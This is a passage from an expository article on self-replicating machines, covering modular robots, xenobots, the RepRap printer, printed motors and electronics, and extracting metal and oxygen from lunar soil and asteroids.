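The new robot was not yet a copy of its parent, because it had six links instead of seven and lacked the stick that did the lifting. The main experiment showed that a tetrahedron can pick up a seventh link, so the steps of a complete cycle have been shown separately. The paper does not report a run in which the new robot completes the cycle by collecting its stick, taking up a position on the platform and lifting the next robot.

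Truss Links have demonstrated a form of repair in which a robot replaces a faulty module. A tetrahedron connected to a fresh link, dropped a walking-stick link representing one with a dead battery, toppled over twice and picked up the replacement. This does not mend the faulty module, so this kind of repair can continue only while new links are available.

### Robotic Budding

In October 2026 the same laboratory reported complete copies in *Robotic Budding*. Each module has two triangular segments with two motor-driven joints between them, so it can lie flat or fold up. It carries its own battery and controller, and five magnets at each end pull it towards other modules. The pull falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance makes it a sixteenth as strong, and a robot has to get close before the magnets can make the connection.

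Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of robot from these modules, a "trilobite" with three and a "seal" with five. Copying a seal involves four stages.

1. Five spare modules lie scattered around the parent. A person watches and sends it one command at a time: step forward, turn left or turn right. The parent moves to each module in turn until the magnets connect.
2. When all five have docked, they lie flat and are still attached to the parent.
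3. The new modules fold up into the shape of a seal.
4. The operator starts a pre-programmed sequence in which parent and offspring pull in different directions until the magnets between them let go.

The operator then had the new seal make several turns to show that it could move by itself. The trilobite went through the same process with three spare modules.

Zhang and colleagues represent each robot as a graph, with a dot for every module and a line for every connection. Structural reproduction requires the graphs of both parent and offspring to match that of the intended design. They point out that this is necessary but not sufficient, because a flat seal and a folded one have the same graph. A second measure tracks where the modules end up. It is the number of original modules in the parent plus the number of new modules in the offspring, divided by the total number of modules. Here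 the result was (5 + 5) ÷ 10 = 1, because the parent kept all its modules and the offspring was made entirely of new ones. If the two seals had exchanged one module, the result would have been (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.8. The measure distinguishes budding from splitting in half, but it does not measure autonomy.

Each robot was copied only once, so the failure rate is unknown. The operator steered every docking and judged by eye whether the magnets had connected, because the modules have no sensor to confirm it. Nobody has yet tested whether an offspring can copy itself. Zhang and colleagues state all these limits and call the work preliminary.

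When all the modules are identical, Chirikjian's ratio of the whole robot to its most complicated part equals the number of modules, which is 3 for the trilobite, 4 for the stack of cubes and 5 for the seal. For such robots, the formula of Lee, Moses and Chirikjian reduces to the number of modules divided by the number of elements in each. If the elements are two motors, a controller and a battery, the seal scores 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 and the trilobite 0.75. Including the ten magnets lowers the scores to about 0.36 and 0.21. The seal scores higher than the trilobite on all these measures, although it uses the same module and needs the same kind of help.

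### Frog cells that gather other cells

A biological experiment has produced more generations. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) used xenobots, small clusters of frog stem cells that swim in a dish. If the dish also contains loose cells, the swimming clusters push them into piles. The cells in a pile stick together and can develop into a new cluster that also swims.

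In four of five trials, the xenobots stopped replicating after one generation, and in the fifth they stopped after two. An artificial intelligence program then searched for a better shape for the first parents and found a C. Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* reports that replication continued for four generations with this shape. The University of Vermont also counts four, from children to great-great-grandchildren. Douglas Blackiston, one of the biologists, told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, that there were "four or five".

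Nobody steers the clusters, and the loose cells lie in no particular arrangement. The clusters do better than the robots of *Robotic Budding* on control and generations. But each loose cell is far more complex than any module described above, with its own chemistry, energy store and complete set of genes. The researchers obtain these cells from frog embryos, prepare the dish and add the cells to it. The clusters do not feed, and according to Kriegman and colleagues they run down after 10 to 14 days.

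All the lines died out, as one would expect of a replicator below the von Neumann threshold, although the C shape delayed this.

### Order in place of intelligence

Lipson's first robots copied themselves without steering in 2005, but his laboratory's 2026 robots needed a person for every docking. The difference lies in where the parts were, since the cubes used in 2005 were at two known points, while the spare modules of the seal lay scattered on the floor. A machine can therefore need less intelligence to copy itself when its surroundings are orderly.

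| System | Supplied parts | How parts and builder meet | What guides the assembly | Copies reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego robot, about 2003 | Four subsystems, one with a programmed controller | Lines on the ground lead the robot | Program on board | One generation |
| Cubes, 2005 | Four identical cubes with motors and microprocessors | People fill two fixed feeding points | Fixed program in every cube | One generation |
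| Tiles, 2005 | Two kinds of tile with sensors and controllers | A shaken air table causes random collisions | The original string and simple rules in every tile | Repeated copying while the tiles last |
| Frog cells, 2021 | Loose living cells | Clusters sweep through a dish of cells | No steering | One or two generations; four from C-shaped parents |
| Truss Links, 2025 | Bars with motors, batteries and Wi-Fi | Slopes, a ledge and a slotted platform help | A person at a keyboard | A six-link robot from a seven-link parent |
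| *Robotic Budding*, 2026 | Three or five identical modules | The parent walks to scattered modules | A person steers every docking | One generation |

Chirikjian's entropy measure can quantify this exchange. Suppose, for illustration, that a loose module can lie in any of 100 places on the floor and face any of four ways. If all 400 combinations are equally likely, the module's entropy is log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6 bits, and five such modules have about 43 bits in total. A module at a feeding point has zero entropy because its position is already known. When the modules are scattered, the robot's motors have to be directed using information about where they lie. In *Robotic Budding*, a human operator provides this information by looking at the modules and entering commands. Each command is a choice among three and carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so five modules would take roughly 27 commands even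 if none were wasted. The real number must be much higher, since most commands only move the robot a step closer.

The shaken table needs no feeding points or steering, but tiles may collide many times before the right one arrives at the right angle, and something has to keep shaking the table. Bray and Groß add that such an outside force usually works only within a bounded arena. A tile that drifted off the edge would be lost.

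A robot could also find scattered parts with its own sensors. Zhang and colleagues plan to replace their operator this way, and the task doesn't look especially hard for modern machine vision, because the modules are all alike, the floor is flat and there are only three commands. But adding sensors would make the modules more complex, and so harder for any future factory to make. Wyder and colleagues expect that cameras and similar sensors would require a more powerful computer in each link instead of a simple microcontroller, and they already consider the links expensive.

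One camera above the floor could guide all the robots at once and keep the modules simple. Wyder and colleagues plan to start with something similar, a central controller that they assume has the exact position of every link. The robots would then depend again on information from their surroundings, and a second site would need another camera and controller.

Relying on ordered surroundings is reasonable, and industry does it routinely with conveyors and jigs. But a stack of cubes that copied itself perfectly could still work only on its powered floor until someone or something built another floor. The seal can in principle work on any flat surface, but each seal building at the same time as others needs its own operator.

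## Machines that make their own parts

A replicating factory would have to make the motors and chips that the modular robots received ready-made, so it would also need machines that shape material, not just machines that join modules. The best-documented attempt is RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print many of its own components.

### A printer that prints printer parts

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, began the RepRap ("replicating rapid prototyper") project in 2004. Its printer pushes a 3 mm plastic filament into a heated nozzle, which lays down a thin thread of melted plastic to build an object in layers. This process puts very little force on the machine, whereas a milling machine needs a massive cast base to resist the forces of cutting, and that base would be hard to copy. Bowyer's group also ruled out any process that used lasers or ink-jet heads, because the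 printer probably could not make those parts.

*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) explains that Bowyer never meant the machine to reproduce alone. He took the idea from the way flowers and bees benefit each other. The printer makes a kit of parts, people assemble it, and in return they get a machine that can also print useful goods. Anything it could not print had to be cheap and easy to buy anywhere in the world. That rule is sensible for a machine in a home but doesn't help on the Moon, where delivering a kilogram of ordinary bolts costs as much as delivering a kilogram of anything else.

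The first production model, Darwin, dates from May 2007. It is a cube about half a metre across, with a frame of steel rods joined by plastic brackets. A commercial printer made the first set of plastic parts, and Darwin then printed a second set. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009), the thesis of the engineer who designed Darwin's mechanics, reports that the first copy cost about £300 in total and that its printed parts took about 100 hours to make. Vik Olliver, a project member in New Zealand, spent about 20 hours assembling it.

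The copy worked as well as the original. On 29 May 2008 it finished its first part, a belt tensioner for its own use. This only began a second generation, though owners later printed whole sets of parts for other people. Printing also needed some handwork. On one part, Sells had to clean out the smaller holes with a drill and peel off the layer of plastic that had kept the part from warping.

Everything else was bought: the rods, belts, nuts and bolts, three motors for the axes and a fourth for the filament, the circuit boards and the wiring. The hot end, the assembly that melts the plastic, was also bought, because a printer cannot make a working nozzle from the plastic that the nozzle has to melt.

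| Part of Darwin | Entries in the count | Why Darwin could not print it | Industry behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner bracket | 1 | It could | A plastics plant, for the filament |
| Steel rod | 1 | Printed plastic is too soft and too rough | Steelworks and precision finishing |
| Nozzle | 1 | Plastic would melt | Brass making and a lathe |
| Stepper motor | 1 | It could not lay wire or form magnets | Copper wire, electrical steel and magnets |
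| Circuit board | 1 | It had no way to make electronic components | Chip factories and many other component makers |

A corner bracket and a circuit board each count as one part. Printing the brackets means Darwin no longer needs the plastic-moulding industry, but it still needs all the other industries in the table.

### One printer, several closure figures

Sells found that Darwin printed 13 per cent of its own parts by number. Nuts, bolts and washers made up 73 per cent of all parts, and leaving them out raises the printed share to 48 per cent. He preferred to count parts because each one is a distinct element of the design, but he noted that this method counts a whole circuit board as one part.

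The printed share of a machine depends on whether a circuit board counts as one part or many. In a machine of 1,000 parts, Sells's percentages give 130 printed parts, 730 fasteners and 140 other bought parts. Suppose ten of the 140 are circuit boards with 50 components each. Excluding fasteners, printed parts make up 48 per cent of 270 parts if each board counts as one, but 17 per cent of 760 if the components are counted separately.

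The printed share of the machine is even lower when measured by mass or cost. Jones and colleagues report that Darwin weighs 14 kg and uses 1,200 ml of printed plastic, with materials costing €500 in total. If the printed parts were solid polylactic acid, the plant-based plastic used for the first copy, they would weigh about 1.5 kg, or 11% of the machine's mass. At an assumed price of €25 a kilogram, they would cost about €37, or 7% of the materials cost.

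| Way of counting | Share that Darwin printed |
|---|---|
| Number of parts, without fasteners | 48% |
| Number of parts, with fasteners | 13% |
| Mass | At most about 11% |
| Cost of materials | About 7% |

The cost figure understates the value of the brackets because it counts only their raw plastic. But all four figures leave out the desktop computer that turns a design into instructions for the printer, and they include parts Darwin made from plastic that somebody else supplied. Jones and colleagues suggest that owners could make polylactic acid from a small starch crop, although one step requires drying the lactic acid until it contains less than one part of water in ten million.

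None of these measurements supports the claim in RepRap's building instructions that Darwin can make "the majority of its own component parts". Another page of the RepRap website gives the share as 70 per cent. In Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), an admirer who had helped to buy one of the first Darwins in the United States responds "Well, kinda" to the project's description of the printer as "humanity's first general-purpose self-replicating manufacturing machine".

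Sells predicted that the printed share could reach 67 per cent in about a year, and then 94 per cent after roughly two years' work on new print heads for resin, metal and flexible plastic. Much of the first increase would have come from replacing bolts with glue, which raises the printed share without the printer making anything new and makes the machine harder to repair. The 94 per cent also relied on printed resin replacing the steel rods and the brass nozzle. Steel is more than 60 times as stiff as a typical hard plastic, so a plastic rod of the same size would bend more than 60 times as far under the same load. Brass suits the nozzle because it conducts heat well, which resin does not.

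The next model, Mendel, weighed half as much as Darwin and cost less, but by late 2010 it still printed only 48 per cent of its parts, fasteners excluded. Its designers had added rolling bearings to make it more robust. Some owners replaced these with plain bearings, which raised the share to 57 per cent.

Four machines existed at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 two and a half years later, a doubling about every three months. They could not tell how many of these came from other RepRaps. The total includes machines that companies cut from sheet material and sold as kits, and every machine needed motors and chips from ordinary factories. The growth therefore shows how fast people will build a cheap, useful machine when industry already makes the difficult parts.

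### Casting parts and making tools

Matt Moses, then a graduate student at the University of New Mexico, used casting instead of printing. Between 1999 and 2001 he designed a set of blocks cast from polyurethane resin and built them into a machine that moved a gripper along three axes. Freitas and Merkle report that its range of movement was enough to assemble a duplicate, but it could not cast its own blocks and needed external control. Jones and colleagues add that the structure, made from 16 kinds of snap-together part, was not stiff enough to finish a copy without help.

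Moses later worked with Chirikjian at Johns Hopkins on what they called a cyclic fabrication system, a network of tools, materials and processes that can make most of its own components. *Towards cyclic fabrication systems for modular robotics and rapid manufacturing* (Moses, Yamaguchi and Chirikjian, 2009) reports a manipulator that handles modules of the type it is built from, a direct-current motor made largely from raw materials, and some basic manufacturing tools. The motor is the most important result, since RepRap had to buy all its motors. But these were separate experiments, and the cycle is complete only when the manipulator runs on motors the system has made and uses such motors to build the next manipulator.

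A crude machine can cast an accurate part if it has an accurate mould. The builders of Darwin cast its toothed pulleys because the teeth were slightly too fine for the printer. They used printed moulds with a length of bought drive belt, which evidently gave the teeth their shape, so the precision came from the belt factory. Olliver avoided the problem by replacing one of the belts with the kind of ball chain used for bath plugs. The pulleys for this chain have features coarse enough for the printer to make.

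### Bearings and accurate surfaces

A sliding bearing needs a straight, smooth surface. Darwin's moving parts slid along steel rods on plastic bearings, and Sells judged that the printer could make the bearings but not the rods. He suggested using hinged linkages instead, which guide a part in a straight line without a sliding surface.

In the simulation by Kabamba and colleagues, an uncorrected robot arm passed on growing errors. Machine tools can avoid this because a maker can compare and correct surfaces after cutting them. In the nineteenth century, the English engineer Joseph Whitworth promoted a way to make flat metal plates using three plates, none of which has to be flat at the start.

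1. The fitter coats plate A with dye and rubs it against plate B. The dye marks the places where they touch, and the fitter scrapes away these high spots until the plates touch all over.
2. A and B now match, but they may not be flat, because a bulge in one can fit a hollow in the other.
3. The fitter therefore compares each of them with plate C in the same way, and repeats the round until every pair matches.

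The third plate rules out the bulge. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the heights of the three plates' bulges, counting a hollow as negative. Two plates match only if their bulge heights add to zero, so *a* + *b* = 0, *a* + *c* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 0. The only solution is *a* = *b* = *c* = 0. Three plates could still share the same twist, so the fitter also turns them between comparisons.

A screw lets a person position a cutting tool far more finely than the hand alone could. If the screw moves the tool 1 mm with each full turn, an error of one degree in turning the handle shifts the tool by only 1/360 mm, or about 3 thousandths of a millimetre.

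These methods make precision possible without an accurate parent machine, but they have depended on skilled people. A fitter has to judge which dye marks matter, take off a few thousandths of a millimetre at a time, and know when to stop. An automatic factory would need a machine that could do the same, and instruments to measure the result.

The owner of a new RepRap printer sets its adjusting screws, using digital callipers, until it prints as accurately as its parent. Jones and colleagues conclude that copying need not make the machine worse, and they admit that the callipers come from outside the system. They thought the printer could perhaps calibrate itself using the interference of light, but called this a "heroic effort" to avoid using a tool so easy to buy. Leland's *Design construction and characterization* describes a fabrication machine built as a step towards self-replication,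 with its accuracy measured by ISO standards. Builders could test both parent and copy this way to show whether accuracy had been lost.

### Motors

A motor combines materials that a simple printer cannot handle together: magnetic metal, conducting wire, insulation and sometimes permanent magnets. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, regards the motor as the central problem. He argues that a system able to print a complete motor, with its sensors and control electronics, could print almost any machine.

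His group's first design used wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that shortens by about 4 per cent when heated. Pairs of wires pulled in turn on a cam to rotate a shaft. The rough layers of the printed plastic version caused too much friction, so the group rebuilt it in aluminium and steel. The metal version turned with good force but at only about one revolution per second, because each wire had to cool before it could pull again. Cooling would take longer on the Moon, which has no air to carry away the heat.

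The group then made an ordinary electric motor with a core of thin steel layers separated by plastic, and this ran much better. A changing magnetic field drives loops of current through solid metal, which waste energy as heat, and the plastic breaks up these loops. When the group printed the steel layers, it had to print them as one piece, joined by small struts, because of the cost. The struts let current pass between the layers, which makes the layers less effective at breaking up the loops. Somebody also had to wind wire around a bobbin, fit it over the core and assemble the cores into a rotor.

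Ellery found no fundamental obstacle and concluded that self-replicating machines were "within reach", but his prototypes support a weaker claim. They included printed parts for motors but no fully printed motor. The steel core came from a commercial printer that uses a laser, and Ellery considers lasers hard for a replicating system to make. He would rather melt the metal with an electron beam, whose source is a kind of vacuum tube.

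Strong permanent magnets need rare-earth metals, which are scarce in lunar soil, so Ellery proposes to use coils for both the moving and the fixed parts of the motor. This makes the motor's position harder to control. RepRap's stepper motors turn by a fixed angle with each pulse, so the printer can track its position by counting pulses. Ellery's motor would turn freely, so precise work would require a sensor to measure its position and a circuit to correct it.

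### Sensors

Some sensors are simple. Sells printed a prototype switch with a plastic spring. Such a switch could detect when a printer's moving part reaches the end of its track, but it would still need metal contacts to work. A variable resistor, which is little more than a sliding contact on a strip of resistive material, can also measure position.

Other sensors need special materials. Ellery plans to measure force with quartz, which produces a voltage when squeezed. The Moon has no natural quartz crystals, so a factory would have to grow them from silica. He chose selenium, a material used in Victorian experiments, to detect light because it does not need the precisely controlled impurities of a silicon detector. The first selenium solar cells converted only about 1 per cent of the light into electricity. Temperature sensors can also cause problems. The small one in RepRap's first hot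 end became inaccurate above about 200 °C, but one of RepRap's plastics required 240 °C, so the team had to buy a different sensor.

### Circuits and chips

Wiring is the easiest part of electronics to make. In the 1940s the British engineer John Sargrove built an automatic production line for radios. Molten zinc filled grooves and hollows moulded into a slab of Bakelite, an early plastic, to form the wires, resistors, capacitors and coils. Sells adapted the idea by using a heated syringe to deposit a metal with a low melting point in channels 2 mm wide in a printed part. In 2007 Evan Malone and Hod Lipson went further and made a complete relay, a switch operated by an electromagnet.

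A controller also needs components, such as transistors, in which one signal switches or amplifies another. Sells cites a radio tag, presented in 2008, whose makers printed every part, including the transistors. It held a single bit, and making it required three kinds of printer. Ellery considers printed plastic transistors too unstable, and their ingredients too complex to make from lunar materials.

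Silicon chips would solve the performance problem, but Ellery estimates that a modern chip factory costs about $10 billion, enough to buy the materials for more than ten million Darwins. Such a factory uses about 30 physical and chemical processes. To make a chip, it deposits a thin film on a silicon disc, projects a pattern onto it, etches away the unwanted areas, adds controlled impurities and cleans the surface, then repeats similar steps for each layer. The finest wires in a modern chip are about 100,000 times narrower than Sells's metal tracks, so a speck of dust can ruin a chip. The factory therefore needs filtered air, very pure water and chemicals, and optical equipment that is among the hardest machines to build.

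This equipment cannot simply be scaled down with output, because making even one chip requires the whole chain of processes, whereas a workshop can print a single bracket. A motor controller could use much coarser chips, like those of the 1970s, and a plant for these would be far smaller than the one Ellery has in mind. It would still need pure silicon, furnaces, patterned masks and a range of hazardous chemicals, none of which a small factory needs to make brackets, rods or motors.

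Ellery's alternative is the vacuum tube, in which a hot metal surface inside an evacuated container gives off electrons. Tubes need no chip factory, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours, or more than 26 years. But they are large and use a lot of power. A processor of the mid-1970s had about 5,000 transistors and used around 1 watt. If a tube replaced each transistor and its heater took 2 watts, the processor would need 10 kilowatts, while all of Darwin ran on about 60 watts. Even if the tubes lasted as long on average as the BBC tube, one of the 5,000 would fail about every two days.

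To reduce the number of components, Ellery suggests doing without a general-purpose processor. His group built an analogue circuit that imitates two nerve cells and used it to steer a small robot around obstacles. A very simple circuit can therefore do a useful task, but the group had not yet printed one. Each circuit does only the job it was designed for, so Ellery proposes printing a new one for each task. RepRap's owners use a desktop computer to work out the nozzle's path through every layer of any object they choose to print. A factory would need a great many single-purpose circuits to do the same.

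## Materials and energy from lunar soil and asteroids

RepRap printed with supplied plastic, and Ellery's group built its motors from refined metal. A factory in space would have to make its own feedstock from the rock around it. Engineers call this use of local materials in-situ resource utilisation (ISRU). The Moon has plenty of the common metals, but nearly all of them are bound to oxygen, and separating them takes a lot of energy.

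### What the Moon has and lacks

Regolith is the loose soil and broken rock that covers the Moon. In *Improving molten regolith electrolysis with zirconia-based hollow anode technology*, Yu, West and colleagues list the oxides in an Apollo 16 soil sample from the lunar highlands. Converting those oxides to elements gives about 45 kg of oxygen, 21 kg of silicon, 15 kg of aluminium, 12 kg of calcium, 3 kg each of iron and magnesium, and 0.2 kg of titanium per 100 kg of soil.

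The dark lava plains, called maria, have more iron and magnesium and less aluminium and calcium than the highlands (Marks, 2026, *From moon dust to moon colonies*). They are also the main source of ilmenite, an oxide of iron and titanium. A factory at the south pole, where the soil resembles highland soil, would have plenty of aluminium but would need to dig at least 30 kg of soil for every kilogram of iron.

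Other elements are much scarcer. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts carbon at about 100 parts per million, so even a perfect process would need 10 tonnes of soil to yield 1 kg. Plastics, rubber seals and lubricating oils need carbon or hydrogen, and nitrogen is scarce too. Copper is also rare, but Ellery would make wiring from aluminium instead, and Marks mentions calcium, a good conductor that oxidises at once in air but would survive in the lunar vacuum.

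Ice in the permanently dark craters near the poles could supply some of what is missing. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) count on it for hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, and conclude that the Moon has every element that a healthy industry needs. The best direct evidence comes from a single impact in 2009, when NASA crashed a spent rocket stage into one such crater and measured about 5 or 6 per cent water in the debris, along with compounds of carbon and nitrogen. Nobody has dug up any of the ice, and a machine working there would need power from outside because the craters get no sunlight.

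*Hybrid lunar ISRU plant* (Ikeya, Guerrero-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compared making oxygen from dry soil with extracting water from icy soil, and found the uncertainties too large for a clear choice. Ice yields no metals (*Lunar Resources*, 2014), so a replicating factory, which needs them, would have to process dry soil in any case.

### What asteroids would add

Astronomers classify asteroids by the light they reflect, and three classes matter here. M-type asteroids are thought to be rich in metallic iron, nickel and cobalt, which would save most of the energy needed to separate metal from oxygen. S-type asteroids consist mainly of silicate minerals like those on the Moon. C-type asteroids contain carbon, and many also contain water held in clay.

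Ellery proposes using carbon monoxide to separate the metals in an M-type asteroid. The gas combines with nickel at about 55 °C and atmospheric pressure, and with iron at about 175 °C and 100 times that pressure. Both compounds are gases, so a plant can separate them by distillation and then break them down into pure metal and carbon monoxide, which is reused.

The amount of water an asteroid would supply is less certain. *Optimized Bucket Wheel Design for Asteroid Excavation* (2017) assumes for its design that the soil is 5–10 per cent water and that heating it to 1,000 °C drives the water off. Ellery cites reflected-light measurements that suggest the clays on the surfaces of many C-type asteroids have already dried out. But the 121.6 g of material that NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft brought back from the asteroid Bennu in 2023 is largely clay that contains water. It is also nearly 5 per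 cent carbon, several hundred times the lunar figure. A factory's builders would have to sample their chosen asteroid first.

No single type of asteroid contains all the materials needed, and different types follow different orbits. Asteroids are also difficult to mine because their weak gravity barely holds the soil or the digger in place. Ellery therefore prefers the Moon as a base, with asteroid material brought in for the elements the Moon lacks.

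| Site | Gravity | Sunlight | Distance from Earth | Round-trip signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, most places | One-sixth of Earth's | About two weeks of day, then two of night | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds |
| Moon, high ground near the south pole | One-sixth of Earth's | More than 70% of the year at the best spots | 384,000 km | 2.6 seconds |
| Near-Earth asteroid | A thousandth of Earth's or far less | Similar in strength to Earth's, with no long night for a free-flying array | Changes constantly | Seconds at a close pass, over half an hour on the far side of the Sun |
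| Main asteroid belt | Very weak on all but the largest bodies | About a tenth to an eighth of the strength at Earth | Roughly 270–630 million km | 30–70 minutes |

### One process from soil to metal

Most methods of extracting metal need a chemical that the Moon lacks. Molten regolith electrolysis avoids this need by melting the soil and splitting it with an electric current.

1. An excavator fills a hopper, and a screw feeds soil into the reactor. Some plants would first sort the soil to concentrate the iron-bearing grains.
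2. Heaters melt the soil. They are necessary because solid soil barely conducts electricity.
3. Once the soil is molten, the current itself keeps it at about 1,600 °C. The melt would eat through most containers, so the reactor is designed to leave a crust of solid soil around the molten core, which protects the walls.
4. At the positive electrode, the anode, oxygen leaves the melt as gas. At the negative electrode, the cathode, metal collects as a liquid. Iron comes out first, then silicon.
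5. The plant draws off the metal and the spent melt, and starts again.

Aluminium is the most abundant metal in highland soil but one of the hardest to extract by electrolysis. It should follow silicon at a higher voltage, though the evidence is mixed. *Products of Molten Silicate Electrolysis*, an account of early experiments, lists oxygen, iron, silicon and their alloys as products, and describes aluminium, magnesium and calcium as possible in theory but not yet observed. *FarView* (2024), a proposal for a radio telescope made from lunar soil, reports that laboratory tests have since extracted aluminium. When Yu and colleagues ran a small cell on simulated highland soil, nearly all the iron was gone after about 90 minutes and the cell then produced mostly silicon.

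The product also has to suit the machines. Ellery gives a silicon content of 3 per cent for electrical steel, which is used in motor cores. An operator could get close to this by stopping the process soon after the iron runs out, but this would leave most of the soil's silicon and all its aluminium in the melt. Metzger and colleagues expect early lunar refineries to produce crude "mongrel alloys".

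The largest test so far was at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida in late 2024. A reactor built by the company Lunar Resources melted 25 kg of simulated soil in a vacuum chamber (Toro Medina, Meier and colleagues, 2026, *Large-Scale Demonstration of Molten Regolith Electrolysis for Oxygen Production*). Electrolysis ran for nine hours and the temperature passed 1,700 °C. The reactor released oxygen equal to 2.3 per cent of the soil's weight, roughly a twentieth of the oxygen in such soil. The team let the melt solidify and took a sample from the core. They left feeding in fresh soil and removing the metal (steps 1 and 5 above) for future work.

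### Energy, electrodes and reagents

Toro Medina and colleagues report an efficiency of 0.3 moles of oxygen per kilowatt-hour, or about 375 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. The actual energy use may have been higher. Producing each oxygen molecule transfers four electrons, so the reported current of 210 amperes could release at most 63 g of oxygen an hour, slightly below the reported average of 70 g. Rounding or a varying current might explain the gap, but the reported figures leave no allowance for wasted current. At the reported 45 volts, even a reactor that wasted no current would use about 540 MJ per kilogram.

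These figures should fall, because most of the energy went into heat. *Lunar Resources* cites estimates of 60–120 MJ per kilogram for the eight most practical ways of making lunar oxygen. Schreiner, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Integrated Modeling and Optimization of Lunar In-Situ Resource Utilization Systems* that large, well-designed reactors could run at little more than 3 volts. The high figure is so far the only one that comes from hardware rather than calculation.

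The energy needed to produce a kilogram of metal depends on the metal. Removing 1 kg of oxygen frees about 3.5 kg of iron from iron oxide, but only 0.9 kg of silicon from silica. At 375 MJ per kilogram of oxygen, iron would take about 110 MJ per kilogram and silicon about 430 MJ.

Schreiner and colleagues also found that a plant making 10 tonnes of oxygen a year could produce its own mass in oxygen in 52 days. This is not the time the plant would take to copy itself, because it is made of metal, ceramics and solar cells, and the model does not include equipment for drawing off metal.

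*Analysis of an In-Situ Material Production Concept for Potential Thermal Applications* (Guerrero González, 2020) is a better guide because it follows metal from the ground to a finished part, a radiator. The modelled plant at the lunar south pole digs 800 tonnes of soil a year and turns it into 15 tonnes of oxygen and 6.7 tonnes of iron-silicon alloy, so each kilogram of alloy takes about 120 kg of soil. The plant weighs 1,100 kg and uses 61 kilowatts. If it runs all year and all the energy is attributed to the alloy, each kilogram takes about 290 MJ.

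His plant also needs 237 kg of new electrodes from Earth every year. In less than five years, these replacements would together weigh more than the plant itself. Operating 1,024 such plants would take more than 240 tonnes of electrodes a year.

The anode wears fastest because it conducts electricity while exposed to corrosive melt and hot oxygen. Yu and colleagues report that nobody has found a material that does this without wearing away. Current reactors use iridium, which loses about 8 mm a year, or 180 kg per square metre of anode. The world's mines produce about 7 or 8 tonnes of iridium a year, enough to replace the annual loss from about 40 square metres of anode.

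Yu and colleagues built an anode that keeps its platinum out of the melt. The platinum collects electrons behind a shell of zirconia, a ceramic that lets oxygen pass through as charged atoms. The anode worked for up to 12 hours in a cell holding 20 g of simulated soil, but the shell degrades slowly in the melt and seems to have begun to leak current after about seven hours. The platinum and zirconia parts would also be imported, at least at first.

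Oxygen forms bubbles on an ordinary anode, and in the Moon's weak gravity they grow larger and take longer to float away. A layer of bubbles blocks the current and can stall the process. Marks reports that Blue Origin has relied on computer simulations to adapt its reactor to lunar gravity, since all its experiments take place on Earth. The hollow anode would avoid the bubbles by releasing the oxygen inside the shell.

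Other processes run cooler but consume or circulate reagents. In molten salt electrolysis, the soil stays solid in a bath of calcium chloride while a current draws out the oxygen. *A Comprehensive Review of Lunar-based Manufacturing and Construction* (2024) reports that Lomax and colleagues recovered 96 per cent of the oxygen from simulated soil this way at about 950 °C. The process leaves a mixture of metals that still needs separating. The Moon has little chlorine, so the plant would have to wash the salt out of every batch and reuse it. If it lost 1 per cent of the salt each time, half would be gone after 69 batches.

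Hydrogen can also strip oxygen from ilmenite, leaving iron and titanium oxide. The plant then splits the resulting water to recover the hydrogen. But *The Proposed Silicate-Sulfuric Acid Process* (2021) puts the yield at only about 5 per cent oxygen by weight, because hydrogen has little effect on the silicates that make up most of the soil.

*System analysis of an ISRU production plant* (Guerrero Gonzalez and Zabel, 2023) compared all three methods for a plant at the south pole. According to Yu and colleagues, molten regolith electrolysis gave the most product for the mass of the plant. This measure suits a mission that pays to launch every kilogram. A replicating factory would also need a plant it could rebuild, which would be difficult for a reactor with iridium anodes.

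### What has worked, and where

All the metal extraction described above took place in laboratories on Earth or in computer models, and the laboratory work mostly used simulated soil. The same is true of solar cells. In 2023 Blue Origin made a working prototype cell from simulated soil. Marks reports that the company planned a test in 2026 in which simulated soil would enter a set of machines in a vacuum chamber and a solar cell would come out, without anyone touching anything in between. That would be a major advance in automation, but it would still take place in Earth's gravity. On the Moon, the cells would also need glass covers, because the company calculates that radiation there would destroy a bare panel within "a few tens of days".

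MOXIE, a toaster-sized instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover, is the only device that has extracted a useful material on another world and measured the output. It made oxygen on Mars 16 times between April 2021 and August 2023, producing 122 g in all, at up to 12 g an hour. It drew in Martian air, which is mostly carbon dioxide, heated it to about 800 °C and split off oxygen through a zirconia-based ceramic like the one in Yu's anode. MOXIE is good evidence that such ceramics can survive a launch, a landing and repeated heating. It is much weaker evidence for processing soil, because the air needed no digging, melting or sorting, and the process yielded no metal. The rover supplied its power, and engineers on Earth scheduled each run.

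Lunar missions have not got as far. In March 2025 a commercial lander carried a NASA drill and gas analyser to the Moon's south polar region to look for ice, but it ended up on its side. The drill extended and moved as commanded but did not reach the soil. China's Chang'e 6 brought back nearly 2 kg of soil from the far side in June 2024, and scientists have studied it on Earth.

Asteroid missions have collected samples, but none has refined them. China launched Tianwen-2 in May 2025 to bring back material from a small near-Earth asteroid, and NASA's Psyche spacecraft is due to reach a large M-type asteroid in 2029. As of October 2026, nobody has reported extracting metal from soil or rock on another world, and no machine there has a working part made from extracted material.

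### How energy limits copying

Even if all these processes worked perfectly, the power supply would limit how fast a factory could copy itself. The shortest possible copying time is the energy needed to make a kilogram of machinery divided by the power available per kilogram of factory.

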